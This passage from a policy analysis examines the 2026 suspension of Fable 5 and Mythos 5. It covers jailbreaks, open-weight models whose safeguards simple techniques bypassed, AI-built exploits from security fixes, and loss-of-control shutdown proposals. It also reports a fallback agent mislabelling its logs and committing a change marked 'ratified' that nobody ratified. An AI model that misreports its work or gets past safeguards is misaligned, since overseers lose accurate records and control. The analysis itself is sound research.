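But a task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials had reason to fear that someone would extend the technique to reach those abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities, but it doesn't explain in its post how hard anyone tried to extend the technique, or give success rates for the other models.

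Later benchmark results show that a match on one task can be misleading. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

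Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it wanted its product back. The government has not published a comparison of its own. Officials doubted whether the model's guardrails were as secure as the company had suggested, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report by Cai and Haslett (2026). That doubt concerns what the next jailbreak might reach, and a comparison on minor bugs can't settle it.

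The closest thing to a government view of the substitutes is an assessment of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, which came out in the month of the order. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Officials were therefore right that nobody could download a model as capable as Mythos 5 in June. This is consistent with Anthropic's tests because they covered much easier tasks.

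Outside specialists tended to agree with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the open letter of 14 June. SC Media reported that its signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that they listed much the same substitutes as Anthropic did. Many of them presumably wanted to use the models, so they weren't neutral either. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 a week later. If Axios was right, by the last week of the suspension another American company had a model at least as good at some of the work that worried officials.

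The government's best remaining argument is that officials couldn't be sure the jailbreak would not be extended to Mythos-level attacks. Suppose they saw a 5% chance that someone could extend it that far, and a withdrawal would prevent 1,000 units of harm in that case and none otherwise. The withdrawal would prevent an expected 50 units of harm, which might justify taking the model offline for a few days while testers tried to extend the jailbreak. Each failed attempt should lower the 5% estimate, so the argument gets weaker as the suspension goes on.

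### How far behind open-weight models are

Even if no other model can do the same work when a model is withdrawn, one soon will. Researchers estimate the delay by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability to estimate how far behind open-weight models are. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI published Barry's estimate in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A few months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had released *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. One simulated attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it.

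| Ability | Date of estimate | Best open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General, American models only | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |

The gap limits how long a withdrawal can keep an ability out of general reach. If a provider withdraws a closed model a months after launch, and open-weight models match it g months after launch, the limit is g − a months. In Raschka's scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro is higher than Fable 5 ever was. Its weights came out on 4 November, so if Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 for good on 12 June, anyone could have downloaded a model of greater general ability 145 days later.

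The specific abilities that alarmed officials spread almost as quickly. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and restricted it to trusted partners. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had judged in the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and so may be biased, but the timing roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate.

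These figures are rough. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Headline figures may therefore understate how long a withdrawal can last before open models catch up. But Barry's estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap in hacking may have narrowed since. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

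Withdrawing a model therefore does the most good soon after launch, which is also when the fewest customers depend on it. Once a model has been public for a year, withdrawing it because of a general ability is nearly pointless, since a downloadable model probably has the same ability.

Uren (2026) went further two weeks into the suspension, arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting such models no longer made sense. Given CAISI's findings, that claim was too strong in June. A few months can be valuable if defenders use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. But a temporary withdrawal gives defenders only as much time as it lasts, and Fable 5's lasted less than three weeks.

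It is still unclear how much harm those months prevent. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden change in their scale. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admitted he was nervous about it. Many of those disclosures came with fixes, so they may reflect defenders' work as much as attackers'.

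### Dangers a withdrawal can and cannot stop

If only one model has a fault, the provider can nearly always end it by withdrawing that model. When OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, users had no reason to look for the fault elsewhere, so r was close to zero. The main exception is when the fallback has the same fault.

Withdrawal also works against misuse that depends on the provider's own servers, for example because no other model has the necessary ability. Price rarely gives attackers a reason to stay with a provider. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far, however. An attacker who can do the job with an open-weight model will probably save money by switching.

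Withdrawing a model does little to remove a danger if the same ability is already available elsewhere. Ament, Edelman and Barry (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what each fix repaired and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The method worked on six recent releases. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. But no AI company could have prevented this by switching off a model, because Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3's weights. Mozilla can reduce the danger by shipping its fixes sooner.

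Stolen weights are a harder case still, because withdrawing the model cuts off everyone except the thief and anyone the thief has shared the weights with. Security teams may then need the same model to find the flaws the thief is finding. The provider might do better to keep serving defenders and cut off the public only if its safeguards have also failed.

Nor can a withdrawal disable exploit code that an attacker has already saved. That takes a repair to the vulnerable software.

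### Defenders lose the model too

The June order cut off every Project Glasswing partner from Mythos 5 for two weeks, and partners outside the group of US organisations approved on 26 June lost access for longer. The partners were the organisations best placed to use any extra time the order gave defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. If a withdrawal is meant to give defenders a head start, taking away their best tool defeats much of its purpose. Officials reduced this loss by restoring access to approved organisations first.

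The open letter's signatories argued that security teams needed AI to fix flaws "faster than our adversaries", according to Defense One (2026). This is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that Mythos-class models weren't uniquely good. If attackers could get the same results from GPT-5.5 or Kimi, so could defenders, and withdrawal took little from either side. The signatories also joked about how aggressively Fable 5's protections blocked security work, so defenders probably lost mostly ordinary coding help when it went offline, but the loss of Mythos 5 was more serious.

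However, defenders may have fewer substitutes than attackers. Unlike criminals, a bank's security team may need approval before using a new model and may not be allowed to use Chinese ones.

### Where the users go

People who misuse a closed model may find the model they switch to easier to misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, but the same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

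The provider also can no longer monitor anyone who leaves. Anthropic can search Fable 5's stored traffic for attacks, but nobody monitors a model running on a criminal's own machine. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, by the security researcher Joshua Saxe, bases much of its argument on this kind of private use. Someone who had struggled to get past Fable 5's filters could plausibly do more harm after switching, even with a weaker model.

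Most legitimate users had a safer alternative in June, because Opus 4.8 was still available from the same company. Some had other reasons to leave. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach after getting refusals from American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that businesses were also moving to open-weight models to save money. Frequent withdrawals would give customers another reason to leave, but there are no public figures on how many left because of the June suspension.

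### Evidence that would settle a case

The most useful test would give the same tasks to the jailbroken model, to the best substitutes, including at least one open-weight model, and to a person with ordinary security software. The tasks have to be hard enough that weaker models fail some of them, which Anthropic's were not, and testers should record time and cost as well as success. They should also try to get the jailbroken model to go beyond finding known flaws and build working attacks on unpatched software.

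Someone other than the provider should run the test. CAISI has the skills and sells no products, but it is part of the department that issued the June order. A second tester, such as AISI, would therefore make the result easier to trust.

The provider can estimate M from its logs. If only Amazon's researchers had used the technique, little harm had happened yet, whereas hundreds of accounts sending similar prompts would have suggested that an attack was under way. The provider can't tell from the logs where misusers go afterwards. Investigators could look for traces of other models in later attacks, but that would take weeks and miss careful attackers.

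Testers could probably have made the first comparison for Amazon's jailbreak over the weekend after the order. If the jailbroken Fable 5 had done no better than Kimi K2.7 on the hard tasks, there would have been little safety reason to keep it offline on Monday. A score close to Mythos 5's would have justified keeping it closed to the public until Anthropic had fixed the safeguards.

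## What a sudden withdrawal does to customers and running agents

Keeping Fable 5 offline for a weekend of testing would have done little harm if its customers could easily have switched to another model. People who want providers to act at once and people who put continuity first disagree largely about how easy switching is. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day can pick another model from a menu. Switching is harder for a company whose agents are halfway through several hundred tasks, because the new model has to continue work it didn't start.

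### An agent that stops between two steps

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. The program that runs an agent, known as a harness, keeps a record of the task and sends it to the model at every step, along with descriptions of the tools it can use. The model returns a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a payment system. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. A single coding task can take dozens or hundreds of these exchanges.

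Suppose an agent is refunding 1,000 customers, paying each one and then marking that customer as paid. The provider withdraws the model just after the agent pays customer 412, before it marks the payment. The next request returns an error and the work stops, with 588 customers still waiting and only 411 marked as paid. If a new agent continues from the list, it pays customer 412 again, and if it starts from the top, it pays all of the first 412 customers again. A payment system can prevent this if it is built to reject a second refund with the same reference number.

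After the error, the harness may stop and report the problem, keep retrying, or switch to a fallback model and continue. Switching is convenient in a chat but riskier when an agent is issuing refunds, because the new model has to work out from the record which refunds the old one had finished. An engineer's blog post, *Fable 5 Went Dark, and the Runbook Was Missing*, describes a coding session in June that displayed a banner and switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task. The post also cites the news site BleepingComputer, which reported that existing Fable 5 sessions ended in errors and new ones opened on Opus 4.8 or the account's default model.

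### Failures that look like normal work

Gene Kim, who writes books about running software reliably, had agents working when Fable 5 disappeared. His account is one practitioner's recollection, retold by the technology publisher O'Reilly. Several long-lived agents ran a personal system he had built, which had about 50 code repositories and 50,000 lines of code. The day before the model disappeared, he had heard that it would go away in ten days, and he had begun getting it to write documentation that a weaker model could follow.

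On the evening of 12 June, two of his main agents dropped to Opus 4.8 in mid-conversation. He turned off twelve timers and a list of scheduled jobs so that nothing would start unsupervised, but one job still ran at 3 a.m. One agent labelled its log entries "Fable" all day while running on Opus. A change went into the main code marked "ratified" although nobody had ratified it, and the dashboard stayed green the whole time.

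Part of the trouble was an outdated help message in the program that everything else relied on. Opus read there that a command didn't exist and stopped. Fable 5, the stronger model, would find evidence that the command did exist, check the source code and run it anyway. Because Fable 5 had been working around the fault, nobody had needed to fix it. Gene Kim recovered within a few hours, mainly because he found documents that Fable 5 had left about 80% drafted and never filed.

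On the Saturday after the withdrawal, Mykola Kondratiuk tested his most important workflow, which turns a specification into a list of engineering tasks, on another company's model (*Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, 2026). The terse instructions he had refined for his usual model produced vague output, and he spent about 20 minutes rewriting them. One step also needed a tool that fetched live data. The backup model requested the tool in a different format, and the harness ignored the request without reporting an error, so the model answered from old data. Kondratiuk says he noticed only because he was looking for problems.

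A site moderator said the post appeared to be partly AI-written, and neither man ran a controlled test. But a larger study, Hyungjin Lukas Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026), found the same kind of failure. Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models. Of the 180 changes that reviewers confirmed as genuine, 14 followed a silent failure. In one case, a dog-breed identifier caught the error and told every user they had a golden retriever.

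For a customer, a silent failure can be worse than an outage. An error message stops the work and alerts someone, whereas plausible but wrong output goes on to the next person or program. A provider that counts failed requests after a withdrawal will miss this damage, because the requests succeed.

### Handing half-finished work to another model

Researchers have begun to measure how well one model continues another's work. The largest experiment, *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), used 500 real software bugs from GitHub, each with tests that check whether a repair works. The team paired a strong and a weak model from the same company (Claude Opus 4.7 with Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna) and switched between them at seven points in each task. The experiment included 58,000 runs, counting the single-model runs used for comparison.

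Switching from the strong model to the weak one is the closest match to losing Fable 5 and falling back to an older model. The strong model's file edits always stayed in place, but the weak model received varying amounts of information about the earlier work.

| What happened | Tasks solved, Claude pair | Tasks solved, GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| The strong model did the whole task | 75.8% | 85.8% |
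| The weak model took over with the full record | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| It took over with a summary by the strong model | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| It took over with a summary it wrote itself | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| It took over with the edited files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| The weak model did the whole task | 54.6% | 63.6% |

Even with the full record, switching models led to about ten more failures per hundred tasks for the Claude pair and about five more for the GPT pair. Still, the weak model did better with the partly finished work than it did alone.

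After a withdrawal without notice, the strong model can no longer write a summary, but these results suggest that this matters little, because passing on the full record worked about as well. But with only the files, the weak model solved about five fewer tasks in every hundred and needed 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as it did with the strong model's summary, probably because it had to rediscover what the strong model already knew. A customer who stores the agent's record outside the provider's service therefore keeps most of the benefit of a handover.

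Moving the work back later creates a different problem, because a strong model that took over a task from a weak one did worse than if it had started afresh. The Claude pair solved 69.2% of such tasks with the full record, at $1.61 each. Starting again solved 79.2% and cost $0.90, including the money already spent. With the GPT pair, starting again also solved more tasks but cost more. A customer who gets a withdrawn model back should probably restart unfinished jobs on it, unless those jobs have already sent payments or emails.

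Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, switched models no later than the midpoint of a typical run, and never switched to another company's model. They also kept the same harness and tool format, so their experiment leaves out the kind of fault that Kondratiuk found. The losses they measured may well be smaller than those in a real emergency.

An earlier experiment on the same collection of tasks separates the effect of an interruption from the effect of a new model. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped an agent at up to three points in each of 75 tasks, then had three open-weight models take over, including the one that had started the work. That model needed a median of 99 actions and tool results to finish when it had only the files, but 41 when it had the full record of the earlier work. Since the model hadn't changed, much of the extra work came from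 losing the record.

The record helped successors less with getting the right answer. Of the 181 interrupted states, 110 still needed work. Successors that saw only the files completed 13.6% to 23.6% of those, and successors with the best form of record completed 23.6% to 28.2%. KC and Budathoki left out the easiest tasks and used fairly small models, so frontier models would presumably do better. But if a customer's only fallback is small models, most interrupted work of this difficulty will probably need a person.

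### Inherited habits and missing reasoning

A successor also picks up habits from its predecessor's record. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shopping, travel planning and web research jobs in which later steps depend on earlier ones. A small model normally typed short product searches and bought the wrong item, but after inheriting a larger model's history, it wrote longer searches and bought the right one.

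Much of this benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the larger model's written reasoning but kept its actions and results. In one pair, the small model's average score on the remaining jobs fell from 28.6 to 12.5. With a summary, the score was only slightly higher, at 14.7.

That result may matter a lot for hosted models, because their makers often hide or encrypt the reasoning. *AgentBaton* (2026), which tested handovers 30% and 75% of the way through a task, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reveal its full reasoning and suggests that this may limit what a successor receives. A developer who runs a game on more than 20 interchangeable models commented under Kondratiuk's post that he had never noticed any effect from losing encrypted reasoning. But his game rarely changes models partway through, and a chat in a game probably depends less on old reasoning than a long research task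 does.

Changing models can alter a conversation even when the new model writes only the last answer. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests. One test consisted of questions about a passage, and the other added new formatting and content rules at each turn. For each pairing, they compared the new model's last answer after the switch with the one it gave when it had written all the earlier answers too.

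On the rules test, the change ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. Across the 72 pairings of different models, 16 differences on one test and 18 on the other were statistically significant at the 95% level, while chance alone would produce three or four on each. Weak models did better after strong ones because they copied a good example, but they might still have done worse than the strong model would have, so the gains don't mean that customers benefit from a withdrawal.

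In the passage test, the successor could still read the original text, but it sometimes stuck to the previous model's answers instead of checking them. An agent that takes over a fraud investigation could likewise repeat its predecessor's early mistake. Khraishi and colleagues, most of whom work at the British bank NatWest, recommend replaying old conversations through a fallback model before relying on it and recording which model wrote each turn. Such a record would have revealed the mislabelled logs in Gene Kim's system.

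Standing instructions may also become less reliable when an agent moves to another model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often three models obeyed an agent's stored instructions after pressure. Gemma obeyed them 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. An agent that moved from Gemma to GLM would breach its instructions in about 6 of every 100 tests instead of about 3, which matters if the instruction is never to send money without approval.

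### Moving a finished product to a new model

Simpler products seem easier to move to another model. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions from supplied documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month. They tested 11 models that had passed the company's checks on privacy, bias, licences, cost and regional availability.

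Two of the 11 models couldn't reliably produce the structured output the product needed. A third model had similar trouble until the team added examples to the prompt. The team ruled out others because they were slow or not clearly as accurate as the old model, leaving five. The original prompt worked surprisingly well on the replacements, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it.

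Verint was replacing a model whose retirement was planned, and it could choose from newer, better ones. A customer that suddenly loses the most capable model on the market can only replace it with a less capable one.

Experiments on moving prompts between models give mixed results:

- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts tuned for one model and used them on others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.
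- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found a mean accuracy loss of 1.4% when a logic test's prompts moved between models.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts as far as one model could tolerate. Those shortened for two of the models still worked on every other model tested, with average scores of 96.7% and 88.8%.

A prompt will therefore often still work after a move to another model, but a good average doesn't help a customer whose own prompt fails. Chess puzzles and short logic questions also don't test tool calls. Gene Kim later tried OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that his prompts and skills moved over with almost no effort, although the weaker Opus 4.8 had struggled with the same system. For his kind of work, a rival model of similar ability may be a better fallback than an older model from the same company.

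The amount of code a customer has to change depends on what they built. In Hyungjin Lukas Kim's GitHub study, the median change added 6 lines for software that only sends prompts, 63 for software with agents or tools, and 693 for software built on a customised model. Customised models require the most new code because the customer's extra training doesn't carry over to a new model. In 94% of cases, developers had written the model's name into the source code, so they couldn't switch models by changing a setting.

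Developers were also slow. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, even though providers had announced those dates. Some of the software was probably idle or still working, since reviewers classed only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a live product. Among late changes, 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 27% within a month. If Fable 5's customers had reacted at that pace, most would not yet have switched when the model returned after 18 or 19 days. However, public code includes many hobby projects, and a front-page withdrawal gets attention faster than a notice on a deprecation page.

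### Three days of use and a year of use

Two large advisory firms thought the June suspension did little immediate harm to businesses. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) said the effect on organisations was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Forrester's *Total Recall* said substantial harm to company teams was unlikely because most had tested the model but not yet built it into products. Both firms wrote while the models were still offline and relied on judgement rather than counts of failed tasks or lost revenue. They are probably right about large companies, which rarely put a new model into an important process within three days. Gene Kim's experience suggests individuals can come to depend on one much faster.

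The small effect in June is weak evidence about the effect of withdrawing a model that customers have used for a year, for several reasons. The simplest is that customers would be using it for more things by then. A company that adds two workflows a week has at most one after three days and about a hundred after a year. If one workflow in ten fails silently on the fallback, the company would have about ten such failures to find after a year.

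Returning to an older model also becomes harder over time. In June, a customer's old prompts and settings for Opus 4.8 were only three days out of date, and Opus 4.8 was still running. After a year, the old settings would no longer match the customer's tools, and the provider might have retired the older model. According to trackers Kim cites, a model typically lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

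By the time a model is withdrawn, the staff who used to do its work may have moved on, and workflows may depend on abilities that only the newest model has, as Gene Kim's did when Fable 5 worked around the faulty help message. A list of which programs call which model doesn't show any of this.

Forrester similarly warned that the next suspension may not come so soon after a launch. Gartner advised customers not to accept the provider's automatic fallback everywhere. A company should decide for each workload whether another approved model is good enough, and pause work that can't tolerate lower quality or different tool use. Some work may have to go back to people. For the refund agent, pausing is better because a late refund is easier to correct than a duplicate one.

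### How far British finance relies on outside AI

Financial firms have to plan for such losses, and a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA indicates how much is at stake for them. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important to their business, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Across all AI systems, the share was 39%, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022.

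Highly important systems fell from 16% of all the AI systems firms reported in 2024 to about 7% in 2026, but their number rose because firms reported many more systems overall. The share of these highly important systems that came from outside suppliers rose from 35% to 53%, so their number must have grown by more than half. Some of that growth may reflect which firms answered.

Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI they had bought, compared with 77% for AI they had built, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A firm that relies on these may not even know which model a supplier's product uses.

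According to Wraight, 40% of respondents rate dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect it to be one over the next one to three years.

These numbers overstate the exposure to a withdrawal like June's, because the survey's definition of AI includes much older techniques. The 2024 edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, found that only 17% of uses involved foundation models, the class that includes Claude and GPT. Gradient boosting, a statistical method that firms can run on ordinary computers, was the most common type, at 32%. But suppliers were becoming more concentrated. The three most frequently named model providers accounted for 44% of all named providers, up from 18% in 2022.

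### Other times people lost an AI service

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API returned errors for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the fault to a routine operating system update that disconnected many of its servers' chips from the network. The outage affected far more people than the loss of Fable 5 did, and customers couldn't rely on switching to the company's other models because they ran on the same systems. But when service returned, customers had the same models they had tested, so an agent with a saved record could continue where it had stopped, with no change in its behavior or tool format. A long outage can therefore do less damage to a long task than a quick switch to a model that handles the tools differently.

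OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 hurt people in a way that performance tests don't measure. Some users had talked to the model daily as a companion or adviser, and they described losing it as losing a friend. They found its replacement, GPT-5, colder, even though it did better on most tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged within days that people were unusually attached to particular models and that removing them suddenly had been a mistake.

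OpenAI could fix that mistake by bringing GPT-4o back. That would have been harder if OpenAI had removed the model because it was dangerous, and a technically better fallback wouldn't have been an adequate replacement for these users. OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, that could be several hundred thousand people.

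In February 2026, during the dispute over military uses, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon and similar agencies got six months. A federal judge blocked the order about four weeks later, so it provides only limited evidence about how a phased removal works. The six-month period suggests that officials thought some agencies couldn't safely drop a supplier overnight, even one they had called a security risk. Those agencies needed a fallback from another company because the order covered all of Anthropic's models. In June, the government gave Anthropic's commercial customers no such period, although most of them could still use Opus 4.8.

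It is unclear how much extra traffic any of these events sent to rival services. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all had trouble on the same morning. Some reporters suspected that ChatGPT's users had overloaded the other two, but had no traffic figures to confirm it. No such figures seem to be public for June 2026 either.

Planned retirements suggest that most of the load stays with the same provider. Among the changes whose destination Hyungjin Lukas Kim could identify, only about 8% were moves to a different company, and another 16% added a second company alongside the first. If customers behave similarly in an emergency, withdrawing one model will mainly shift load to the provider's own older models, and rivals' spare capacity will matter much less than if the whole company had failed.

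## How much notice to give, and a standard for staged shutdown

Supporters of an immediate cut-off doubt that a staged shutdown can be fast enough. Whether they are right depends on how much harm occurs while customers save their agents' work and switch to a fallback.

### When notice is worth the risk

Suppose a provider has decided to withdraw a model. It can cut off access now, or it can restrict the model now and withdraw it after a period of notice. The choice depends on five quantities:

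- p, the probability that the danger is real
- h, the harm per hour if it is real and the provider does nothing
- r, the share of that harm that continues despite the interim restrictions
- T, the hours of notice
- S, the disruption to customers that the notice avoids

Notice adds an expected harm of p × h × r × T, so it is worth giving when:

S > p × h × r × T

Dividing both sides by h × r × T gives the break-even probability, S / (h × r × T). The provider should give notice if the danger is less likely than that, and cut off access at once if it is more likely. The two cases below use made-up figures.

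| | Slow misuse | Fast misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption avoided (S) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Notice (T) | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Harm per hour (h) | $2 million | $20 million |
| Share left after restrictions (r) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Harm during the notice, if the danger is real | $9.6 million | $240 million |
| Break-even probability | About 52% | About 2% |

In the slow case, the provider can give a full day's notice even if there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. In the fast case, a 2% chance is enough to rule that out. A better filter wouldn't change this much, since even if it cut r to 0.2, the break-even probability in the fast case would still be only about 5%.

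The provider can also choose a shorter notice, and the first few minutes probably save the most, because that is when agents stop safely. Suppose 15 minutes' notice avoids $2 million of disruption, four hours avoids $3.5 million and a day avoids the full $5 million. If the danger has a 30% chance of being real, the comparison looks like this:

| Notice | Disruption avoided | Expected harm, slow misuse | Expected harm, fast misuse |
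|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $2 million | $0.03 million | $0.75 million |
| 4 hours | $3.5 million | $0.48 million | $12 million |
| 24 hours | $5 million | $2.88 million | $72 million |

With slow misuse, four hours is the best of the three notice periods, because extending it to 24 hours adds more expected harm than it prevents. With fast misuse, only the 15-minute notice is worth giving, and only until the danger is 80% likely to be real. A staged shutdown can therefore be fast enough in quite serious emergencies if its first stage lasts only minutes.

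### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats harm as an average, which works badly for rare disasters. If a day's notice adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 billion, it adds $10 million of expected harm, twice the disruption it avoids. Some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, are irreversible and have no sensible price. A sudden withdrawal might also cause harm of this kind, such as deaths in an emergency service, so a provider can't assume that cutting off access is always the cautious choice.

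It also assumes that customers' failures are independent. If thousands of customers switch to the same older model in the same minute, that model may slow down or fail, so notice is more valuable because it spreads the load. But the fallback may have the same weakness as the withdrawn model, and then the misuse would just move there. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to defeat another company's filters, and the industry holds emergency meetings about whether to withdraw other models as well.

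Attackers can read the notice too, and if they triple their efforts before the deadline, the break-even probability in the slow case falls from 52% to 17%. The provider should therefore have its restrictions in place before it announces the withdrawal. Misuse can also grow even when no notice prompts it. If harm starts at $2 million in the first hour and doubles every hour, it totals $510 million after eight hours, of which $102 million gets past a filter that stops 80%. Even if eight hours' notice avoided the full $5 million of disruption, the provider should give it only if the probability of this harm were below about 5%.

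False alarms make later notices less effective. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many alerts start to assume that each one is false, and customers would probably react the same way. After a few notices that were not followed by a withdrawal, fewer customers would prepare for the next one, so it would prevent less disruption.

Giving notice has another benefit, omitted so far, which is that testers can keep working while customers prepare. If the testers find that the alarm was false, the provider can cancel the withdrawal and spare customers all the disruption. This is a strong reason to give notice when the evidence is weak and a filter is already blocking most of the misuse.

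The calculation is more useful in advance, when a provider is deciding how much time to allow for each kind of danger. Nobody will know p or h accurately during an emergency.

### What existing rules and proposals cover

Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and company frameworks on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume, but a few have useful provisions. Chinese rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, require a provider that limits or stops a service because of a major security threat to store the records. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, makes developers and providers fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities require a suspension when necessary.

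Research proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover other parts of a standard. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* matches the response to the severity of the incident. For the lowest class, it proposes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, and for the next, shutting down networks and denying computing power. For the highest class, it accepts catastrophic collateral damage, including shutting down power supplies, to prevent human extinction or a comparable outcome. That may be right for a system that has escaped its operators, but few withdrawals of a hosted model would need anything so drastic, since the provider can stop answering requests.

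*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* says that people must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the system can carry it out, and that no technical or operational dependency should prevent an emergency shutdown. For a hosted model, the second requirement implies that a customer's failure to prepare a fallback can't be a reason to keep a dangerous model online.

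Other proposals focus on communication. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a direct line to cloud operators so they can shut down the hardware when the developer asks. The *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests vetting outside experts in advance to help repair a model during the emergency. Some cloud contracts already cover withdrawal. According to *Beyond Training*, Google's cloud has special consent and revocation procedures for certain advanced models, including Fable and Mythos.

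The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to a full shutdown sequence. The U.S. House bill would have officials consider requiring graduated measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company that receives an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users how the order might affect them and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. But the bill doesn't specify which measures come first, and as Perez points out, it sets no time limit on an emergency order and no conditions for lifting it.

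### Four levels of response

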